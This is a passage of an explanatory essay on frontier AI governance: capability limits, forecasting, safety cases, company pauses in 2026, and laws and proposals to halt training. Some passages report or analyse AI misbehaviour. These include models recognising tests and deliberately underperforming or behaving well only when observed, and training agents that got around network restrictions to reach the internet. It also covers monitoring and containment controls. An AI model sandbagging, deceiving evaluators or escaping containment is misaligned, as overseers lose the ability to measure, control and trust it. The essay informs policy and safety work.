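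GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, but o1 and o3 are more capable. A limit on loss that allowed o3 and forbade GPT-4.5 would have stopped the wrong model. Such a limit could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier kind of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions another of Anthropic's worries, that companies would spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Abilities could jump once the limit rose.

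The last column of the table is Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests into a single scale. One common way to build such a scale, borrowed from school exams, is to estimate a difficulty for each test and an ability for each model at the same time, so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%, and one whose ability is two units higher should score 88%. This shared scale lets researchers compare models that took different tests and add harder tests as models master the old ones.

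An index like this includes the effects of reinforcement learning, but it measures general ability rather than danger. A model that is strong at mathematics and weak at biology might score the same as one with the opposite strengths. Kaplan therefore proposes using several measures together, including overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Companies can track the last of these before a model is finished. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic began to publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute.

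None of these measures is settled. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### Deciding before the model exists

A ban on developing a model has to begin with a forecast of the model's risk, because a company can't test the model until it has built it.

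Developers make forecasts by training a series of smaller models, measuring how the loss falls as they add compute and data, and extrapolating to the size they plan to build. Kaplan thinks loss is a good predictor of how strong a model will be after pretraining. It is much harder to predict whether the model will have a particular dangerous capability, or what reinforcement learning will add.

Trends can also change. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Extending the old trend over the nine months to November would have predicted a drop of less than 0.02, but at the new rate the drop was about 0.12.

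Anthropic's index shows a similar surprise. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February 2026, when the index was rising by roughly 16 points a year. At that rate, a new model would have scored about 156 two months later, but Claude Mythos Preview scored about 161. If a law had banned training any model that would score above 158, a forecast from the trend would have allowed Mythos Preview. Anthropic had better information than the trend, since it knew how it was training the model. The next Opus model scored close to the earlier trend, so the jump wasn't a lasting change of pace for every Claude model.

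A margin of safety can allow for such errors. Suppose that forecasts on this index are right on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points. A model forecast to score exactly at the limit then has an even chance of exceeding it. To reduce that chance to 1%, the forecast has to be about 9 points below the limit, which is more than six months of progress at the old rate. A wide margin therefore rules out many models that would have stayed within the limit.

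A company that checks a model during training can start with a smaller margin, because it can stop if the model is learning faster than expected. But a half-trained model doesn't follow instructions well, so ordinary tests may reveal little. The Frontier Model Forum suggests measuring how well such a model predicts scientific or technical text, which can give an early sign of what it is learning about a subject such as biology.

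The company would need to stop before the model reached the limit. Suppose that the limit is 160, that a model can gain 2 points between two checks, that measurements may be 3 points too low, and that reinforcement learning could later add 15 points, about the difference between GPT-4o and o1. The company should then stop pretraining when it estimates the model's ability at

160 − 2 − 3 − 15 = 140.

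Three-quarters of that margin is for reinforcement learning. The company could shrink the margin by finishing pretraining and running a separate check before the next stage. But the weights would then exist, and a thief who stole them could finish the training. More precise measurements would also shrink the margin a little. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* describes a method for better estimating the uncertainty in Epoch AI's index.

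A company can also apply a threshold to a forecast instead of a model. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic did this in November with a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A document dated one day earlier gave Anthropic's view that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. Both statements can be true, but the forecast is more useful for deciding whether to build the next model.

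### Safety cases and the burden of proof

No single measurement can settle whether a model is safe enough, so some safety researchers want developers to write a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its main claim rests on smaller ones, each with its own evidence, so a reviewer can see where the argument might fail.

In the cyberattack example, the main claim would be that the model adds less than 1 percentage point of risk. It would depend on three other claims: that about ten groups would attempt an attack, that the safeguards prevent nine-tenths of the added risk, and that the chance of theft is below 5%. The evidence for these might be a government intelligence assessment, a contest to break the safeguards, and a security audit. If each of the three claims independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance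 that all of them are true is only 0.9³, or 73%, so the safety case as a whole can be weak even when each part is well supported.

For a weaker model, the case can be much shorter. If the model can't help with a serious attack even without safeguards, it doesn't matter how good the safeguards are or whether someone steals the model.

A skilful writer can also make weak evidence sound adequate in a safety case. Larsen and colleagues think a limit on perplexity is harder to manipulate than a promise to write a convincing safety case. Older industries have had this problem too. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

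Outside reviewers can reduce this danger if they get enough access. When the testing group METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research, Anthropic gave it a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the argument relied substantially on unpublished evidence. Without that access, outsiders could have judged only whether the argument sounded reasonable.

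Rules also need to determine what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose that reviewers' estimates of a model's added risk run from 0.2 to 5 percentage points, and the limit is 1 point. The developer may not build the model if it has to show that the risk is within the limit, but may build it if critics have to show that the risk is over the limit. Estimates for frontier models are so uncertain that the choice of who bears the burden of proof could decide most cases.

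Raman and colleagues favour "affirmative safety", which puts the burden of proof on the developer. This is reasonable because the developer has the model, the test results and the money to run more tests, and will earn most of the profit. Critics usually can't examine a model that the company hasn't released.

But proving that a model meets such a limit can take more testing than is practical. To show with 95% confidence that a model does something dangerous less than once in 10,000 attempts, a developer needs about 30,000 attempts without a single failure. That is feasible for short chatbot exchanges but very expensive for tasks that take an agent a whole day. A rule that required this proof before training would forbid every new frontier model, because a model can't be tested until it has been trained.

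A more workable rule would increase the developer's burden of proof with the model's abilities and with each stage of development. Before training, the developer would have to justify its forecast and its schedule of checks, and show that it could stop. If the model then stayed below the capability thresholds, critics would have to give a specific reason to worry. If it crossed one, the developer would have to show that its safeguards kept the risk under the limit before training the model further or letting its staff use it widely.

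### When a model recognises the test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere, which isn't true of models that recognise tests. Pachocki expects models to recognise tests more often as they improve, and one of Raman and colleagues' case studies is about models that deceive their evaluators.

How far a passing result can be trusted depends on what the test measures. In a test of ability, the model may deliberately do worse than it can. A developer can partly guard against this by training the model on similar tasks and checking whether its score suddenly jumps, which would suggest that it already had the ability. In a test of behaviour, more training is a poor remedy because it may teach the model to recognise tests better.

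Repeating the test doesn't help much either. The 30,000 attempts in the earlier calculation count as separate evidence only if the model might fail each one. If it recognises all of them as tests, they amount to a single observation that it behaves well when it recognises a test. A developer with the burden of proof would then need other evidence, such as records of the model's behaviour in closely monitored real work or signs of its aims from inside the model. If critics had to prove the model dangerous instead, a dangerous model that recognised every test would pass, because they would have no failure to cite.

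## Have AI companies ever held back from developing a model?

AI companies have delayed releases, restricted who could use a model and, in 2026, paused some training for days or weeks. No company has publicly abandoned a model because it was too risky to build. Several have promised to stop development if necessary, but their promises have large gaps, and Anthropic withdrew one of the clearest in February 2026.

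### What the companies have promised

AI companies' promises to hold back models are in their safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these frameworks as of December 2025. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI set conditions only for halting a release, though both signed the Seoul pledge, which also covers development.

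OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, has separate rules for release and development. If a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, OpenAI rates its capability as "High" and must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, OpenAI rates its capability as "Critical" and must have adequate safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model.

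Meta states its commitment most plainly, writing "we will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk. However, Meta counts only the harm that its model would "uniquely" make possible. Once a rival has released a model that can help with the same attack, that harm may no longer count, and Meta could continue without changing its policy. Google DeepMind avoids this problem in its threshold for biological and similar weapons by comparing the model with a world without generative AI.

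Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, commits the company to delay development in only two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or produce two years of AI progress in one year. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all rivals with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

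Neither commitment applies when a close rival has weak safeguards, which is when a race is most dangerous. That may well be the situation now. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the threshold for a highly capable model, but it has no obvious lead over OpenAI, and few people would call OpenAI's safeguards strong after the break-in at Hugging Face. The policy therefore probably doesn't require Anthropic to delay anything, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases.

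| Framework | Trigger | What it requires | Who decides | If a rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Highly capable model, plus a clear lead or rivals that all have strong safeguards | Delay development until the risk is contained or Anthropic matches its rivals | Chief executive and a safety officer, sometimes with the board and a trust | No duty to delay if a close rival has weak safeguards |
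| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Critical capability | Adequate safeguards during development | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group | OpenAI may adjust its requirements |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | A "critical capability level" without adequate safeguards | Conditions for halting development, by METR's count | The company | No change to the weapons baseline |
| Meta (as of December 2025) | Critical risk that Meta can't reduce | Stop development | The company | The model may no longer count as "uniquely" dangerous |

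Google DeepMind and Meta may have changed their policies since METR compared them. OpenAI's exception for rivals received news coverage when the company announced it, including *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025).

All four companies judge for themselves whether they have reached their own limits. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) object that makers of food and medicines can't do this. Their example is Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, which passed Google's early-warning threshold for hacking in 2025. Google responded by speeding up its work on safeguards. That may have been the right response, but Google alone had set the threshold, judged the model against it and chosen what to do.

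Anthropic has added one check on itself. Normally its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether to proceed. If a major part of their case is that Anthropic's model would add relatively little risk given rivals' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must also approve. This prevents the two executives from using a reckless rival as an excuse on their own, though everyone involved could still make the wrong decision.

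### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. Anthropic removed that commitment in its rewrite of 24 February 2026.

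One of the three main reasons Anthropic (2026) gave was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models also exist by the time such trials finish.

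Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as models became more dangerous, but found that US politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, it doubted that any company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report, according to which security that can stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

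In the new policy, Anthropic also explains the change as a collective action problem. If one careful company pauses and the others don't, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do research on the best models. Amodei had already raised this worry about careless rivals. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

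The argument about rivals is a better reason for dropping a promise to stop than the others are. If nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, a cautious company might wait until somebody can. If the necessary security is impossible, the old policy would have required Anthropic to stop, and a promise to stop is meant for that situation.

The timing also invites suspicion. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Anthropic says it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. Changing the policy early is better than breaking a promise once it applies, but it also means nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have kept its promise.

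Some of the criticism concerns the original promise. The employee who led the rewrite conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have read the old policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", with a commitment to pause alone under some conditions. The employee also conceded that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. People may have joined the company, invested in it or argued against regulation because they believed it had made that commitment. *The MisAnthropic Statement* lists the weaker pledge among its complaints.

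Anthropic can reply that a modest promise it keeps is worth more than an ambitious one it would abandon under pressure. The rewrite also added useful requirements, such as regular risk reports, which outsiders must review in some cases. These make it easier to see what Anthropic is doing but don't require it to stop.

### What the companies held back in 2026

In April, Anthropic restricted its new model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in hacking ability. These organisations were to use the model to secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage at finding them was unclear. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests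 to a weaker model.

So the public waited about two months for a model that Anthropic had already built and was using. Later in June, the US government asked OpenAI for a similar restriction. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that officials wanted the company to stagger access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer.

The first halts to training followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had Critical hacking ability, the level at which its own framework required safeguards during development.

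OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it studied smaller ones. It also isolated risky work more strictly and set up automated monitoring of the models' internal activity and actions. If the monitors raise a top-priority alert and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to pause the work. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers.

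OpenAI then continued, and by 11 September, at most five weeks after the warning about Astra, it had launched GPT-6 Astra (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Siddiqui also reports that at a recent staff meeting Altman raised the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, though it might be hard to get them to agree.

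The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic first responded to OpenAI's pause by saying it did not need to slow down. About two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents it had reported in late July. Perhaps it saw this as repair work rather than a slowdown. Nolan reports that Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters.

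Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Anthropic's pause supports his point, because outsiders learned of it only from Anthropic, after it had begun.

OpenAI halted work again on 20 September, after an agent got around network restrictions during training and contacted a public chatbot. The pause covered training, evaluation and any use of tools by its most capable models, but customers could still use ChatGPT. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, the company also decided never to restart that training run and to begin a new one with more training against such behaviour.

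During the halt, OpenAI also held back the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", because it had become more persistent at completing tasks and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes a delay, while the headline of *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (Otago Daily Times) suggests a cancellation. OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November.

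Training resumed on 1 October under new controls, which OpenAI describes in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers for weaknesses. The company reviews each model before its staff can use it and again before release. If monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, and a central system can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also calls for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run.

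Anthropic's next delay, which did not follow an accident, pushed pretraining of its upcoming model back at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November and said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety and security by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay had already helped staff find and fix over 18,000 security issues in internal systems. Anthropic had also put off full internal use of one frontier model.

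The 14-day wait that Amodei announced the same day will cost Anthropic much less than 14 days of progress, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make them 20% faster, the delay is only

14 × (1 − 1/1.2) ≈ 2.3 days.

Even if the new model would double the company's development speed, waiting two weeks to use it would set the company back by only a week. Häggström estimated that six such waits would delay development by 84 days, assuming no progress during them. If each new model would instead increase speed by 20%, the total delay would be 14 days.

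| When (2026) | Company | What it held back | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to June | Anthropic | Public release of a Mythos-class model | About two months | Use by staff and selected organisations |
| Announced in August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller-scale research |
| Announced around the start of September | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Public services |
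| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | Public services |
| From 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date given | Work on later versions |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Work with existing models |
| From 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days per model | Research with older models |

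OpenAI's two timed pauses add up to 25 days, or about 7% of the year, and neither stopped all of its research. They still matter because, before 2026, people could doubt that a leading company would ever interrupt its most important training. Two companies have now done so, at considerable cost, while competing for customers and preparing to sell shares.

### What employees think of the unreleased models

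Some of the companies' employees doubt that such pauses are enough. On 24 November, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies reportedly have models far more powerful than their public ones, and have struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders think these problems can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Employees are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

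OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and that Anthropic might slow down or hold models back.

"Many" could mean 50 people or several thousand, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than others do. But these employees have seen the models, and what they report could lower the value of their own shares. If they are right, the models' residual risk is already too high for release, at least with current safeguards.

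Anthropic is right that using the models only internally would not solve the problem. It would reduce misuse by customers, but not the risks of internal use. The public would also see less of the models and benefit less from them. An internal-only policy might therefore remove much of the pressure to make a model safe while leaving the danger of recursive self-improvement.

### Why no company has given up a model

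The training run that OpenAI refused to restart in September is the closest any company has publicly come to abandoning a model. But OpenAI gave up only that run, in which the model showed unwanted behavior, and planned another to replace it. In the terms used earlier, it chose to redesign. A company could also have cancelled a model without telling anyone, since it would have little reason to announce that it had nearly built something catastrophic.

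One explanation for the record is that no model has yet been too risky to develop. On this view, the frameworks are working. Anthropic found that the safeguards it introduced in May 2025 against biological misuse were feasible at a reasonable cost. When OpenAI thought Astra might have Critical hacking ability, it paused, strengthened its safeguards and then continued, much as its framework required. The incidents that led to the pauses also did little damage.

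But it is hard to check whether OpenAI's new safeguards were good enough, because the company had not specified beforehand what a Critical model would need. In September, six weeks after the warning about Astra, an agent got past the network restrictions again, so containment was still inadequate. However, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person received it three minutes later, whereas in the Medicare case in June, OpenAI had taken almost two months to document the breach.

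The other explanation is that companies change their limits when competition makes it harder to stop. Anthropic gave rivals' behaviour as a reason for dropping its pledge, and its 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei thinks the law should initially require of everyone. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds.

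Rewriting the rules at that point doesn't necessarily weaken them. Nobody in 2023 knew much about the models of 2026, and companies learn most about a threshold when they get close to it. The new rules are weaker if they permit something the old ones would have forbidden. Anthropic's do, because it may now train a model without adequate safeguards if its rivals are careless. Most of OpenAI's changes so far have made its rules stricter, such as the ban on live internet access during frontier training, but its new framework isn't finished, so it's too early to judge.

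The two explanations can both be true. Perhaps no model so far has been too dangerous to build, and the companies would also find a reason to continue if one were. The pauses show that the companies will stop for a few weeks to fix a problem they expect to solve, which is much easier than giving up a model while a rival builds its own. Caution doesn't always put a company at a disadvantage, though. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading the day Amodei announced the delays, although one morning's share price is weak evidence.

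Anthropic will face a small test in January, when it has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough to begin pretraining. It has said it will wait longer if they aren't, but it will make that judgment itself, and it wants to train the model.

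## Who could stop a model from being developed?

No AI law in the United States or the European Union clearly lets officials forbid the training run that Anthropic has put off until January. European officials can take a dangerous model off their market, and in June the US government used trade law to cut off access to two models. But a government would probably need a new law to stop a company from building a model.

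### What existing laws allow

The EU's AI Act gives officials more power over frontier models than any American AI law does. A developer must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ training operations, which may be before training ends. It must then assess the model and reduce any systemic risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and test the model itself, and under Article 93 it can tell the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

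These powers apply to the European market. The act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on sale. The Commission could therefore keep a model from European customers, but it probably could not stop a Californian company from training the model and using it in its own laboratory.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the act, goes further on paper. Companies that sign it promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must add safeguards and reassess the model before proceeding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Commission does check whether signatories follow the code, which is the closest European officials come to supervising a decision to train a model.

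California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, can't be used to block a model's training or release. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below the 10²⁶-operation threshold, so some of these duties may not apply to them.

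SB 53 gives some legal force to companies' own promises, because a large developer has to follow the framework it publishes. If a company promises in its framework to halt development at some threshold and continues anyway, California can fine it. But the fine is at most $1 million per violation, and the company can change its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. A company may also promise less to avoid being fined.

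New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's, so it can't block training or release either. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises a Trump administration proposal to override such state laws without creating a new regulator. Congress had not enacted the proposal as of July.

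China has controlled releases more tightly than the United States has. Under rules from 2023, many companies must pass a security assessment before they offer generative AI to the Chinese public. The rules exempt research and development of systems that aren't offered to the public, so they too apply to release rather than training.

### The June order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before sharing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 with any foreign national, anywhere in the world. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the department relied on a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies.

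American export law can treat showing a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own staff who were not US citizens (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, presumably because it could not quickly check everyone's nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department, calls the controls unprecedented in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

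The U.S. export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the 30 June letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence.

The order restricted who could use two finished models. Anthropic's American employees could have kept using them and could have trained a more powerful one. But frontier companies employ many researchers from abroad, so a longer-lasting order of this kind might have badly disrupted development. The government showed that it can act very quickly against a company, but it didn't set a level of risk that Anthropic had exceeded or say what a safer model would have to look like. Other developers therefore learned little about which models they may build.

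### Agreements without legal force

Since then, President Trump has preferred to let companies regulate themselves. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, they agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training as well as after release.
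2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that hears from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. None of the four layers includes a duty to stop, so a board could decide to continue a training run even after an auditor told it the run was dangerous. According to the accord, governments may eventually turn these measures into law. Amodei, who signed it, told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu, while Sacks treated it as complete.

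More countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from 9 November, but they promised even less. According to The Next Web, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

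| Law or agreement | Status | Can it block training? | Can it block release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | No | Yes, within the EU |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Only if the company itself judges the risk unacceptable | Same |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No | No |
| China's 2023 rules | In force | No | Yes, to the Chinese public |
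| US order of 12 June | Withdrawn after 18 days | Not directly | Yes, to foreign nationals |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | No | No |
| Paris Call | Voluntary | No | No |

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. This was the most detailed proposal from the head of a frontier company.

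Companies would first have to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models for dangers such as hacking and loss of control. Evaluators would also work inside the companies with "employee-like access", much as US bank supervisors work inside large banks. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic already gives such access to METR, SecureBio (a biosecurity group) and Accenture (a consulting firm).

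The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company would initially have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

Finally, the government would block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (Amodei, quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei had also considered limiting the compute that companies use for research. He prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its model safer, whereas a compute limit slows even the safest company. However, capabilities are harder to measure than compute.

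In *AI*, a newsletter post on the proposal, Parekh (2026) points out that these powers amount to "something close to a license to train". An agency could forbid a training run even if it expected no immediate disaster. This would fill the gap in existing law almost exactly. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, which companies would raise as safeguards improve. But Parekh notes that they did not assign any government to enforce those limits.

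Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. A lawsuit can make a company more careful, but courts usually award damages after the harm, and no company could pay for a global catastrophe.

Congress is unlikely to pass all this soon. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes several proposals that came out together in June, including a blueprint from OpenAI and a draft bill by a Republican and a Democrat in the House. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January, and their House leader has called AI regulation a top priority. But a bill needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber, and Trump has said AI companies should police themselves.

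### Four ways to slow American companies

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenarios of rapid AI progress, has suggested stricter measures. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) tentatively proposed four options in *How to pace the US frontier*. They think the government could impose a slowdown with almost no preparation, though preparing would make it cheaper and more effective.

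The simplest option Lifland and colleagues describe is a pause on making frontier models more capable, including models that a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Lifland and colleagues regard the pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

Another option would let some research continue. Companies would have to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving up to 5% for everything else. The publication requirement is useful because an auditor wouldn't have to decide whether a project really counts as safety work. A company that used that 25% to make its models more capable would usually have to share the results with its rivals.

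Instead of dividing up compute, the government could forbid companies to use their newest models for AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggest a wait of about nine months, at least three times as long as Amodei's. If a company finished a model every three months, its researchers would always work with one that was three generations old. The wait would slow progress and also postpone the day when a model is capable enough to sabotage research or secretly shape its successor's aims.

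Their preferred long-term option is a limit on risk itself, which independent assessors would enforce. A company with a strong safety case could go ahead, and one without would have to stop. The example they give is a limit of 1% existential risk per company per month. That sounds strict, but a single company at the limit for a year would impose a risk of

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%,

and with four such companies, if their risks were independent, it would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁸, or about 38%. Few of the people who have suggested an acceptable level of risk would tolerate that for long. Such a limit would also need the reliable estimates of risk that nobody has yet.

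### A treaty against superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. It would begin with the United States and China, whose governments would press other countries to join. Its central rule would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to be monitored. People could keep using existing models.

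The treaty's compute limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 20 times the treaty's limit to train GPT-4 in 2022. The treaty would therefore stop all frontier development, whatever safeguards a company had. To keep the limit effective as algorithms improve, governments would also have to forbid research into some more efficient training methods.

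The draft is the only one of these proposals that matches what Krueger and PauseAI ask for. Its writers accept that the political will for it does not exist. Supporting it makes sense for someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, but someone who thinks the next few models carry a small risk would be giving up a lot of useful AI to avoid that risk.

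### Checking how companies use their chips

A limit on research is ineffective if a company can secretly ignore it. Many proposals rely on records of compute because training and running frontier models takes huge numbers of chips, which are physical objects whose hours of use can be counted.

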